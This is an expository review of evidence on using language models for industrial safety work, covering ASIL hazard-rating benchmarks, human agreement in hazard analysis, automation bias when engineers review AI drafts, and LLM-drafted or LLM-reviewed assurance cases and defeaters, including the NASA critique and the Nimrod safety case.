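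In one example, the experts wrote that the car accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a straight road and left out the slope and the distance, both of which affect whether the driver can stop. But the scenario printed by Wu and colleagues does not mention a slope either, so some of the low scores may reflect details the models never received.

**The ratings.** Accuracy, the share of correct answers, can flatter a model that ignores rare cases. Suppose that of 100 cases, 70 are QM, 15 are ASIL A, 10 are B and 5 are C. A model that always answers "QM" is 70% accurate and useless. Macro-F1 exposes this. For each level, F1 combines precision and recall:

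F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each level, so the 5 cases at ASIL C count as much as the 70 at QM. The model that always outputs "QM" has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1 for QM, which gives an F1 of 0.82. Its F1 for the other three levels is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.21, compared with 1 for a perfect model.

The best macro-F1 for ASIL in SAFARI was 0.261, by GPT-5.5 without written reasoning. Its accuracy was 41.5%.

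| Model | Accuracy, examples only | Accuracy, written reasoning | Macro-F1, examples only | Macro-F1, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5% | 21.4% | 0.261 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.7% | 44.6% | 0.259 | 0.202 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 35.9% | 21.3% | 0.238 | 0.155 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 23.7% | 53.3% | 0.178 | 0.247 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 13.2% | 14.0% | 0.135 | 0.113 |

Across the nine models, written reasoning raised the share of cases needing ASIL A, B or C that were rated QM from 14.9% to 41.0%. For cases needing ASIL C, the highest level in the data, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Rating such a case QM is the most dangerous kind of error because the hazardous event then gets no ASIL requirements, which can remove protection the car needed.

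Yet accuracy rose for at least six of the nine models, probably because QM is a very common label in the data. A model that chooses it more often is right more often but also dismisses more of the serious cases. An engineer who looked only at accuracy could easily choose the more dangerous way of using the tool. Written reasoning did help eight of the nine models estimate how long a car can tolerate the fault before the hazardous event occurs.

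Controllability was the weakest rating, with a best macro-F1 of 0.216, compared with 0.318 for exposure and 0.514 for severity. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing from 40 km/h. At that speed the car would need about three seconds to get there, and the experts judged the harm easy to avoid (C1). The model gave the same exposure and severity ratings as the experts but chose C3, which raised the ASIL from B to D. This error is conservative, but it would make development much more expensive.

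For comparison, Wu and colleagues also wrote a small program that uses fixed rules instead of AI. It rates severity S3 if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved, and otherwise bases severity on the difference in speed. It rates exposure E4 on city streets and motorways and E3 in car parks, and lowers either rating by one step in bad weather or poor visibility. It rates controllability C2 if there is no driver or the other road user is too close, and C0 otherwise.

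The program's macro-F1 for ASIL was 0.171, higher than for 5 of the 18 combinations of model and instruction. It beat 12 of them on severity and 13 on controllability, but none on exposure. The best models clearly outperformed the program's crude rules, though a company could not assume that any particular model would.

SAFARI covers a single malfunction, so models might do better or worse on brake or steering malfunctions. Newer models have surpassed several of those tested. Wu and colleagues also set aside 1,600 cases for training but used them only as a source of examples, and a model trained on them might improve considerably. The benchmark does not measure how completely a model can identify malfunctions and situations, because every case supplies both.

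It also treats the experts' ratings as correct. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior colleague settled the rest. But they were reviewing ratings a workshop had already produced, which probably made it easier to agree than if they had rated the cases from scratch.

Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy report better results for FMEA, with models 70% to 90% accurate at scoring severity, occurrence and detectability. These results do not contradict SAFARI's, because the test used several diagrams instead of thousands of cases and the scores are not the same as an ASIL. SAFARI is the stronger reason for caution because it is larger and has a separate measure for rare, serious cases.

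### How far human teams agree

When a model's hazard list differs from an expert team's, the model may be wrong, but a second expert team's list might have differed too. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports an unusual opportunity to compare two expert teams. Britain's Ministry of Defence was paying two contractors to work on the same requirement for vehicle-mounted equipment, under the same safety standard. Both teams had experienced safety engineers and spent about 350 hours on the related tasks. Independent auditors matched their hazard lists halfway through and at the end.

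| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found by contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards found by contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards in total | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated share found by contractors 1 and 2 | 67% and 49% | 85% and 88% |

The last row is calculated as if the teams' omissions were independent, so it probably overstates what they found. At the midpoint, the teams had only 22 of 56 hazards in common. One team had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, neither of which is an obscure hazard. Differences between the two designs explain some but not all of the gaps.

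Agreement was much better at the end. A model that found 65% of the hazards would look competitive with the contractors at the midpoint but poor at the end. Anyone comparing a model with people should therefore say whether the people's list was a first draft or the result of months of work.

The contractors' severity ratings also varied. They gave the same rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards (66%), but in two cases one contractor rated the hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. The differences usually had a reason, such as a more toxic material in one design.

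Hazard analyses of chemical plants vary in a similar way. *PHAs at Identical Plants* compares HAZOP studies of two processes, each run at several sites. A given hazard was as likely to have been recognised at only one site as at all of them.

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* that experts can rate the same car hazard differently, and that even one expert's ratings can vary over time. In their workshops with international specialists, rules for rating severity and controllability reduced this variation. Khastgir and colleagues also point out that a higher ASIL costs more to develop, which gives manufacturers a motive to prefer lower ones. If that motive influenced any of the workshops behind SAFARI, some of the models' higher ratings may have been right.

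Hospitals also use FMEA, and can compare its results with their incident records. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, teams analysing a hospital's use of two antibiotics left out missed doses, the most common failures in the hospital's own incident database. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre individually scored 34 possible failures from 1 to 10. For half of the failures, at least one kind of score varied by more than five points between staff members. They then agreed on the scores in a meeting, where they also removed two failures and added four.

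People may agree even less about unfamiliar technology. In a user study of *Farsight* (2024), a tool that helps developers foresee the harms of AI applications, raters judged 895 possible harms. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

Experts also miss hazards, so a single expert list is an imperfect reference for judging the models. The models' errors still matter, because a missed hazard can injure workers even if experts would have missed it too. Researchers could combine lists from several teams and, for older systems, add the hazards that later accidents revealed.

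The results of a hazard analysis also depend on the method used. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart derived safety requirements without AI. STPA was more effective than FMEA or fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of causes, but it took longer. A study that compared people using FMEA with a model using STPA would partly measure the difference between the methods.

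Sometimes the alternative to an AI draft is no analysis at all. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a trial in children's hospital wards where staff proposed 19 topics for FMEA in six months, completed 8, and dropped 7 for lack of time. Even a mediocre draft could help in such cases if someone has time to review it.

### What a person finds with AI's help

The robot cell's engineers won't use the draft alone, so they need to know whether engineers find more hazards with a model than without one. No adequate trial appears to have tested this. The studies above compare a model's output with a reference or use expert review. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI hazard-analysis tool. STPA can identify ways to misuse the tool, but it cannot measure how much engineers miss when they use it.

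Some harm is likely because people tend to rely too much on automated advice, which is known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they overlook a problem the tool did not flag. Accepting an invented hazard is an error of commission that mostly wastes money, but overlooking the thrown part because the draft doesn't mention it is an error of omission that could kill someone.

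Anchoring is a related effect in which a first suggestion pulls later judgements towards it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Figures from other professions may therefore not apply to safety engineers.

One of the closer comparisons to AI-assisted hazard analysis comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. These switches corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

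This trial measured errors of commission in a rating task. It is relevant to engineers who ask a model for severity ratings, but it doesn't show how many hazards they would miss after reading an incomplete list.

Searching a program for weaknesses resembles searching a machine for hazards in that nobody knows in advance how many there are. In EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), 24 experts and 24 novices worked out what unfamiliar programs did and looked for faults in them. Each participant solved one task with a language model and one without. With the model, the novices' performance rose by 98%, close to the experts' level. The experts gained almost nothing, and the model's invented findings sometimes made them worse at finding vulnerabilities. If hazard analysis is similar, a company with no experienced safety engineer could gain much more from a model than a company with an experienced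 team.

Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. On a task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it did 19 percentage points worse than those who did not.

### A model of reviewing an AI draft

Siddique expresses these concerns in a mathematical model of how engineers and AI collaborate on safety analysis. Suppose a system has 100 hazards. An engineer working alone would find 85 of them, and an AI's draft contains 65. If both worked independently and their omissions were unrelated, they would find about 95 together.

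An engineer who reads the draft first does worse in this model, for four reasons. The draft sets the categories in which the engineer thinks, which leaves 80% of the possible failures within reach. Checking the draft takes up most of the effort, so only 30% goes into looking for other hazards. The engineer doubts findings that the AI did not make and keeps only 70% of them. And managers who see a draft appear in minutes cut the time for the analysis to 60%. Siddique multiplies these effects:

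0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

With the draft in hand, the engineer is only a tenth as likely to find a hazard it omitted, and so finds only 3 of the 35 missing hazards. Added to the 65 in the draft, that makes 68, which is 17 fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

| Arrangement | Hazards found in Siddique's example |
|---|---|
| One engineer, no AI | 85% |
| AI drafts, one engineer reviews | 68% |
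| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineer does the analysis, AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Engineer lists hazards first, AI then looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique chose these percentages as plausible illustrations and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The 30% is particularly doubtful because it assumes that an engineer with 30% of the time finds 30% as many hazards. Engineers probably find more hazards in the first hours of a workshop than in the last, so the loss would be smaller.

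The comparison in the table is also uneven, because one arrangement uses three engineers. With three reviewers instead of one, the formula for reviewing a draft gives 73% instead of 68%. With one engineer, the formula for separate work gives 84%, which is impossible because the engineer alone finds 85% and the combined list includes everything on the engineer's own list. The values for the separate arrangement are therefore inconsistent with the rest of the example.

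Siddique also calculates that reviewing the draft is at least as good as working alone only if the draft contains at least 74% of all hazards, but the paper's formula gives 84%.

The basic argument holds despite these problems. A draft helps only if it adds more hazards than it causes the reviewer to miss. In the example, the draft contains 65 of the 100 hazards, so the reviewer has to find 20 of the other 35 to match an engineer working alone. Without the draft, the engineer would have found about 30 of those 35, so the reviewer can do up to a third worse on them and still match the engineer's total. If the draft contained 80 hazards, the reviewer would need to find only 5 of the remaining 20, and could do about 70% worse.

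The result also depends on how many hazards the engineer would find alone. If the engineer would find only 60, as might happen in an early or rushed analysis, a draft with 65 is an improvement even if the reviewer adds nothing, provided they don't delete correct entries.

Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers work under each arrangement while researchers record their effort, their independent discoveries and which findings they keep. These studies should also give each group the same number of engineers and the same amount of time. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of a bigger team or a tighter schedule for the effect of the AI.

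Until somebody runs one, the cell's engineers should write their own list before they read the model's draft. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. But the medical experts also gave their own estimates first and still made harmful switches. The engineers should therefore keep their original list and require a written reason for deleting anything from it.

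This order of work saves little time, because the engineers still do the whole analysis themselves, but they benefit from any additional hazards the model finds. A company that wants to save expert hours has to let the draft replace some of the human search, and it can test how many more hazards are missed as a result. It could take hazard lists from finished cells, delete ten known hazards from each and give the shortened lists to reviewers as drafts, while other engineers analyse the same cells from scratch. If the engineers working from scratch find eight of the ten deleted hazards on average and the reviewers find four, reading the draft has halved the reviewers' ability to find what it omits. At that rate, engineers who would find 85 of 100 hazards alone would end up with about 80 if they started from a draft containing 65.

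## AI that drafts and reviews assurance cases

The robot cell's engineers have to build a safety case on their hazard list, and they could ask a language model to help with that too. The idea is most appealing for large systems. Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024) mention in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* that the case for an air traffic control system may run to over 500 pages and refer to 400 documents.

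Researchers have mainly tried using models to fill in a standard argument with the details of a particular system, to look for reasons to doubt an argument, and to review a finished case for faults.

### Filling in a pattern

An assurance case pattern is a reusable argument with blanks. One that fits the robot cell might look like this:

- Goal: The risk of {hazardous event} is tolerable. (Repeat for each hazardous event.)
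  - Goal: {Sensor} fails to report a person within {time} no more often than {limit}.
    - Solution: {Test evidence}
  - Goal: {Controller} slows {machine} within {time} of a report.
    - Solution: {Timing evidence}

Given the hazard analysis and the test reports, a model could turn this pattern into goals G2, G3 and G4 of the cell's case. If the hazard list also included a part flying out of the gripper, the model could fill in the same pattern just as easily. The resulting argument would be wrong, because braking hard when a person appears throws the part. Someone has to notice that this hazard needs a different pattern.

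Odu and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on five systems, including the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system, an underwater vehicle and a pump that gives patients painkillers. They wrote each pattern as formal rules about which element supports which. In nine experiments, they varied how much help the models got from these rules, an explanation of the notation, facts about the system and a worked example. They ran each experiment five times and compared the drafts with cases that people had written.

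With no help, the models wrote drafts whose median similarity to the human versions was at most 0.23, where 1 means identical text. Many drafts had no clear hierarchy, and one used the same letter for strategies and solutions. This experiment did not give the models the pattern, so the score is partly due to their writing a different case, which is not necessarily worse. Odu and colleagues concluded from all nine experiments that the models could follow a pattern but got some of its relationships wrong and did worse than human experts.

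In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang tried the method on self-driving software. They first used a hazard analysis and three of the six AMLAS stages to write a 38-element safety case by hand for the component that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. They then asked GPT-4o to re-create it. The output's average similarity to the handwritten case was 0.21 with a one-sentence request and 0.82 with the pattern and all four kinds of help.

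The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the help given to the model included material the researchers had produced while writing their own version. The model mostly reassembled their work. That could still save time, but people did the hazard analysis and chose the requirements.

The human version is also a doubtful model, and a draft with a perfect similarity score would share its weaknesses. One of its requirements limits the average error in an obstacle's predicted position to 0.001 metres, but nobody can predict a pedestrian's movements to the millimetre. The researchers also assumed that the component had shown no erroneous behaviour in operation, and they acknowledge that Baidu's experts had not reviewed the case.

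### Proposing defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. For the cell's case, a model might propose these:

- The detector's test images may include hardly anyone kneeling, so the test report (Sn1) does not support the miss rate in G3.
- The controller's timing measurements (Sn2) may come from a new brake, so G4 may become false as the brake wears.
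- A worker may run, or lean in with an outstretched arm. G5 says how long a person needs to walk into the arm's reach, so it can be true while the worker still gets hurt.

In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on two assurance cases for which analysts had already recorded 123 defeaters. One case covers the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and the other covers the battery of a small drone. The model was given one claim at a time, with no description of the system. It fully matched more than half of the analysts' defeaters, partly matched over a third, and missed 17.

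Many of the missed defeaters challenged an assumption behind the claim. One collider claim was that the equipment would respond correctly to the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might falsely indicate that the beam was allowed. None of the model's defeaters concerned the choice of signal. In the robot cell, G5 similarly rests on the assumption that people start from the edge of the zone, and the half second is irrelevant if a worker is already beside the arm when it restarts.

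When Gohar and Lutz kept asking for more defeaters for the drone, the model produced five reasonable ones they had not listed. One was interference that the drone has to dodge repeatedly, for example from attacking birds, which does happen. The model also repeated itself and proposed far-fetched defeaters, such as budget constraints. Gohar and Lutz counted how many known defeaters the model found, but not what share of its suggestions were useless, so a company can't tell from the results how much sorting to expect.

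How defeaters are sorted also depends on the reviewer. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, re-examined 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control. Two reviewers had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it described the flaw, its location and why it mattered. Their agreement was low, with kappa between −0.02 and 0.44.

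Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the scores for the flaw and the reason, and report an average F1 of 0.84. This figure appears to count a prediction as correct if it matched either reviewer. The reviewers had mostly disagreed on the defeaters in the test set, and all their scores for these two parts were 1 or 2, so wherever their scores for a part differed, both possible predictions counted as correct. Against one reviewer at a time, the classifier's F1 was between 0.43 and 0.69. It gave the top score 169 times out of 184, while the reviewers did so 102 and 125 times, so it would filter out almost no bad defeaters.

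### Reviewing a finished case

The GSN standard sets out four checks for reviewers, in increasing order of difficulty. Reviewers trace each claim to its evidence, look for structural errors such as loops and unsupported goals, check whether the wording is complete and unambiguous, and judge whether the premises are enough to support the conclusion.

The robot cell's fragment passes the first two checks. A reviewer should object to its wording, because G3 refers to the detector's "share" of the SIL 2 limit without giving a number. The most serious problem, which appears only at the last check, is that one test report can't establish such a low miss rate.

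*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on these four tasks. The test used four published cases of 24 to 76 elements each, three versions of the prompt and five runs of each combination, which produced 960 reviews. One researcher scored them from 1 (best) to 5 for informativeness, coherence and usefulness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an overall average of 1.95 when given step-by-step instructions and a worked example, compared with 2.49 for GPT-4o under the same conditions. Scores were worst for usefulness, on which even DeepSeek-R1 scored about 3 for two of the four tasks.

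The models also rated the cases themselves. They agreed on individual ratings about as often as they would have by chance (kappa between −0.16 and 0.15), even though their averages were all fairly close to the middle of the scale. The cell's engineers would learn very little from any one model's overall mark.

Two of the cases were known to contain duplicate labels and unsupported goals. The models usually found at least half of the duplicates but did not reliably find them all, and they missed some of the unsupported goals. Gemini reported that two goals with the same label both lacked evidence, although one of them had it. A short script could find every fault of these kinds without error. The models also criticised cases for relying on documents that the researchers had not supplied.

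Yu and colleagues had no complete list of the real faults in these cases, so they could not measure what share the models found. Planting faults would help. For example, someone could change the controller's time in G4 from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. Every goal would still have evidence and the diagram would look the same, but the detector and controller would need 0.6 seconds together, and G5 guarantees only 0.5. A reviewer would have to follow the argument, not just check its form, to notice the fault.

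A conventional program could also catch this error if someone translated the claims into logic. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) had Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases into simple logical statements and then back into English. About 35% directly matched the original, 52% had minor differences, and 13% had lost or changed their meaning, in one case by dropping the words "necessary to support safe operations". If each claim independently has a 13% risk of this, the chance that all the claims in a 15-claim case keep their meaning is about one in eight.

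### The NASA review

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center asked whether scientific evidence supported the enthusiasm for these tools. They found 14 works on the subject. Seven proposed generating arguments, six proposed generating defeaters and four proposed translating parts of an argument into formal logic; some proposed more than one of these. Only eight of the 14 described a study of whether the method worked.

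In four of the works, models answered questions about the notation, such as whether a goal can have several sub-goals. The answers are in online manuals, and someone can know them without being able to argue that a machine is safe.

Six works tested whether a model could reproduce what people had written, as Gohar and Lutz did. Graydon and Lehman give several reasons why a good match proves little. The examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model may have repeated text from its training data. They were small academic examples that lacked much of what aviation standards require of a real project. Nobody had established that they were good arguments, as the millimetre requirement in the Baidu case illustrates. The right number of defeaters is also unclear, so a model that produces more or fewer than the human analysts is not necessarily wrong. Graydon and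 Lehman conclude that there is no evidence of an ability that carries over to full safety arguments in any field.

They also ask what a search for defeaters adds to ordinary safety analysis. Many published defeaters are simply failures, such as a loss of power. Some of the new ones in CoDefeater are too, such as a faulty component that drains the drone's battery, a failure that a competent hazard analysis should already have found.

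### The argument about thinking and supervision

Graydon and Lehman also argue that better studies might still produce results unfavorable to these tools. They start from the premise that thinking is the hard part of a safety case. Typing G5 takes a minute, but working out all the ways a person might reach the arm takes much longer, so a tool that writes G5 saves only the minute of typing.

This is convincing for the cell's short case, but less so for a 500-page one, where finding and cross-checking material is a large job in itself. According to slides from the Software Certification Consortium (2025), assurance cases can be large, informal and error-prone, and language models make it possible to analyse such arguments with little effort.

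The next premise is that a model can't do the thinking. Graydon and Lehman expect models to reproduce patterns from training data whether or not the underlying principles apply, and so to perform poorly on unusual cases. They compare the output to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without regard for the truth. In their example, a Google search about safety cases for PES (presumably programmable electronic systems) returned an AI summary that treated the term as personal protective equipment and recommended masks and gloves.

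This is the premise that depends most on which model is used. GPT-3.5 could already generate the idea that birds might attack a drone, DeepSeek-R1 reviewed cases better than the older GPT-4o, and Bloomfield reports a significant increase in capability. An engineer can also check whether birds attack drones, regardless of how the model produced the idea.

If models do make mistakes, people have to supervise them, and Graydon and Lehman's remaining premise is that supervising is a different task from writing. Nobody has measured how well safety engineers do it. The tool may tempt them to take shortcuts, and automation bias adds to the risk. Fluent text also makes supervising harder, because a model can write a confident paragraph about why G3 should be true whether or not there is a good reason. When an engineer doesn't know the reason, their paragraph may well be vague or blank, which alerts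 a reviewer.

Parasoft, which has a commercial interest because it sells software-testing tools, replied to the NASA review that models can usefully draft such documents if developers restrict them to verifiable sources. That restriction is a good defence against invented evidence, but it does not help with G3, where the test report is real and correctly cited yet doesn't justify the claim.

Graydon and Lehman conclude that these tools could reduce safety or fail to save money, and that they remain experimental. That seems to describe the evidence accurately, as it neither supports the tools nor shows that they fail.

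### What better models would change

The models in these experiments date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so some of the faults are probably rarer now, though better models would not remove every objection.

| Objection | Would a better model answer it? |
|---|---|
| Models invent elements, confuse labels and lose qualifications | Largely, and scripts can already check labels and links |
| They accept a claim's hidden assumptions | Partly, but a model can't know that workers prop the door open unless someone tells it |
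| Matching a published case doesn't show an ability to argue safety | No, and newer models are more likely to have seen the published cases in training |
| Nobody knows how well engineers supervise a draft | No, this takes experiments with engineers |
| Fluent text hides gaps | No, and more persuasive text may hide them better |
| Engineers who don't write the case may understand the system less | No |

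Supervision could get worse as models improve. Suppose an older model's draft contains ten flaws and a wary reviewer finds eight, leaving two. A newer model's draft contains only four, but the reviewer has learned to trust the model and finds one, leaving three. The final safety case is then worse, although the draft was better. If the reviewer instead found three of the four flaws, leaving one, the safety case would be better. Only a trial with real reviewers could show which outcome is more typical.

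### Understanding through struggle

Bloomfield distinguishes several ways people struggle with assurance cases. Some struggle and fail to produce a good case. Others struggle with long documents and clumsy tools but still produce a good one. Some produce a good case because the struggle made them understand the system.

An engineer who has to write G5 must ask how fast people move. This may lead her to watch the workers for an hour, see one lean over the conveyor and realise that a walking pace is the wrong assumption. If a model writes G5 for her, she may check the arithmetic, find it correct and never watch the workers. G5 would read the same in both cases until somebody noticed the leaning worker.

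Bloomfield connects this with a principle of British nuclear regulation that safety cases are a way to show understanding. A company that sees the safety case only as a document it must deliver will automate as much of the writing as possible, but one whose purpose is understanding will automate only the work that doesn't contribute to understanding, such as numbering goals and checking references.

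He also describes a research tool that assembles a case from reusable arguments, called "theories", using formal logic rather than a language model. Reviewers can then concentrate on whether each theory is valid and applies to the system, and not on the rest, which Bloomfield calls "knitting". The tool can also identify unused evidence.

It is unclear how much engineers learn from the struggle of writing an assurance case, and Bloomfield calls for separate evaluations of how automation affects understanding and efficiency. Researchers could have some engineers write a case and others approve a model's draft of it. Months later, they could tell both groups that the factory plans to move a conveyor and ask which claims this affects. If the writers identify more of the affected claims, the struggle helped them understand the case. If there is no difference, much of the struggle probably took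 time without adding understanding.

### Writing the case or attacking it

Suppose a model drafts 60 claims for the cell's safety case and three are wrong. The engineers have to find those three among 57 good ones, and any they miss will look like support for the conclusion that the cell is safe. If the model instead proposes 60 defeaters for a case the engineers wrote themselves, and only three are sound, dismissing the other 57 at five minutes each takes less than five hours. That time is justified if one of the three sound defeaters is the worker who leans over the conveyor.

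Using a model to attack the case also leaves the engineers to write it, so they keep whatever understanding comes from the writing. It may also counteract bias. Gohar and Lutz warn that people who set out only to prove a claim tend to favour evidence for it, and cite the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, as an example.

A model's review has elements of both uses. Engineers can treat each fault the model reports like a defeater and check it against the case. The overall mark it gives, or a statement that it found no problems, is more like a drafted claim, because an error there makes the case look stronger than it is. Engineers should therefore use the reported faults and ignore the mark.

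Bloomfield's own trial shows some limits of the approach. He asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to a report on Hardens, a project on digital safety systems for nuclear plants. The two models made different assumptions about what the case covered, and he found the dialogue with them helpful. From the overlap between their lists, he estimated that about 40 defeaters came from a pool of about 70, though he considers the figure speculative, partly because models with similar training data don't give independent samples. Neither model found the defeater he thought most important, although they did find the general class it belonged to.

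He also found the exercise "somewhat addictive" and warns that a flood of plausible doubts can displace the engineers' own thinking. A persuasive but mistaken defeater might lead them to change a sound design. As with a hazard list, the engineers should write down their own doubts before asking the model, and its failure to find more defeaters is only weak evidence that none remain.

Graydon and Lehman suggest a much cheaper alternative to using a model. If models have learned the common kinds of defeater, somebody could list these in a checklist for human reviewers. To compare the two, researchers could plant faults in a safety case and give some engineers the model, some the checklist and some neither. If the checklist worked as well as the model, a company would have little reason to pay for the model and supervise it.

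## When confidence is justified, and what changes when AI judges AI

An assurance case is meant to justify confidence in a claim, which is different from feeling confident or being right. For example, goal G3 allows the robot cell's detector to miss one entry in ten million. Whether the detector meets this goal depends on the network and on what happens on the factory floor. After a month without an incident, the engineers may feel almost sure that it does, but a single test report justifies very little confidence in so low a rate.

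The detector might happen to be excellent, making G3 true even though nobody has good grounds for believing it. A poor detector can also pass a well-designed test by luck, which gives the engineers good grounds for a false belief. A fluent paragraph from a language model can make the engineers more confident without adding evidence.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft, XV230, in Afghanistan. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the Nimrod's safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost more than £400,000. The British government published the independent inquiry into the loss as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

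Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, a reprint of his summary, the safety case missed the key dangers and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

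The claim that the aircraft was safe was therefore false, but confidence in it was high. That confidence came mainly from the flying record, and little of it came from the safety case. The hazard list had so many open entries that it justified much less confidence, whatever its summary concluded.

The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Even 30 years without a fire of this kind would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a fleet-wide rate above one fire every ten years. Such a record would not cover faults that develop as aircraft age.

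Haddon-Cave blamed the way people had prepared the Nimrod safety case rather than safety cases in general. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. In a lecture eight years later, Haddon-Cave (2017) criticised "paper safety" and proposed the name "Risk Cases". The new name might help a little, because someone who sets out to describe risks has less reason to overlook them than someone who sets out to show that an aircraft is safe.

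### Whether assurance cases improve safety

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence on the value of safety cases poor. The main study of their effectiveness relied on a literature review and interviews about people's own experience. Accounts of large projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes". Habli and Hawkins also helped to write AMLAS, so they are criticising the evidence for a method they favour.

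Habli and colleagues consider it pointless to ask whether safety cases have any effect, since they at least use money that could pay for other safety work. They want researchers to compare rival explanations of how safety cases work. Writing the case may help engineers understand the system better, or it may lead them to look for support and ignore contrary evidence (confirmation bias). Some critics would rather spend the money on detailed standards that specify what engineers should do.

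Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is one of the best-known critics of safety cases. In *Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replies that published data, including data from the North Sea, do not support one of her statements about offshore oil and gas. He also thinks she gives the Nimrod too much weight. One bad safety case can't show that the method fails, but Haddon-Cave's belief that a good one would have saved XV230 is a judgement made in hindsight. No controlled comparison settles the matter, and one would be hard to arrange because a company is unlikely to pay for the same safety work twice.

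### Answering every credible doubt

The test for justified belief in Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, is indefeasibility, which comes from philosophy. A belief is indefeasible if no further true information would overturn it. Nobody can check all further information, so in practice engineers look for defeaters until they have answered or openly accepted every credible doubt they know of.

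*Assurance 2.0* (2020) treats the argument as an approximation to a deductive proof, in which the lower claims, if true, should guarantee the higher claim. The robot cell's argument falls short because even if G3, G4 and G5 are all true, the arm can still hit a worker who is beside it when it restarts. Under Assurance 2.0, the engineers would add a claim that the arm cannot restart while anyone is in the zone, and then need evidence for it. They would also build the argument from predefined blocks, which rule out some common fallacies, such as generalising from one specific case.

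*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a recording in which the detector misses a kneeling worker. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. If some training images were also in the test set, the test report loses its value, although the detector may be fine. Engineers can answer this undercutting defeater with a better test, but to answer the recording they must change the detector, the cell or the claim.

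*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes three perspectives within the method. In the positive perspective, engineers build a sound argument and can then use "confirmation measures" to judge how strongly the evidence supports it. A common measure divides the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a good detector passes a test 95% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. A pass is then 19 times as likely from a good detector as from a bad one. If the test images are so easy that good detectors pass 99% of the time and bad ones 90%, the ratio is only 1.1, and the engineers learn almost nothing from a pass.

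In the negative perspective, engineers attack the argument. They can guard against confirmation bias by building a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion, for instance that the cell is dangerous. The residual perspective covers unresolved defeaters, which someone must explicitly accept before the case is complete.

*Assurance 2.0* relates confidence to the severity of defeaters as well as their number. A "Baconian probability" is only a count, so 38|40 means that engineers have resolved 38 of the 40 defeaters they found. The two unresolved defeaters might be the only ones that matter, and nobody has defined how much more confidence 38|40 justifies than 5|5.

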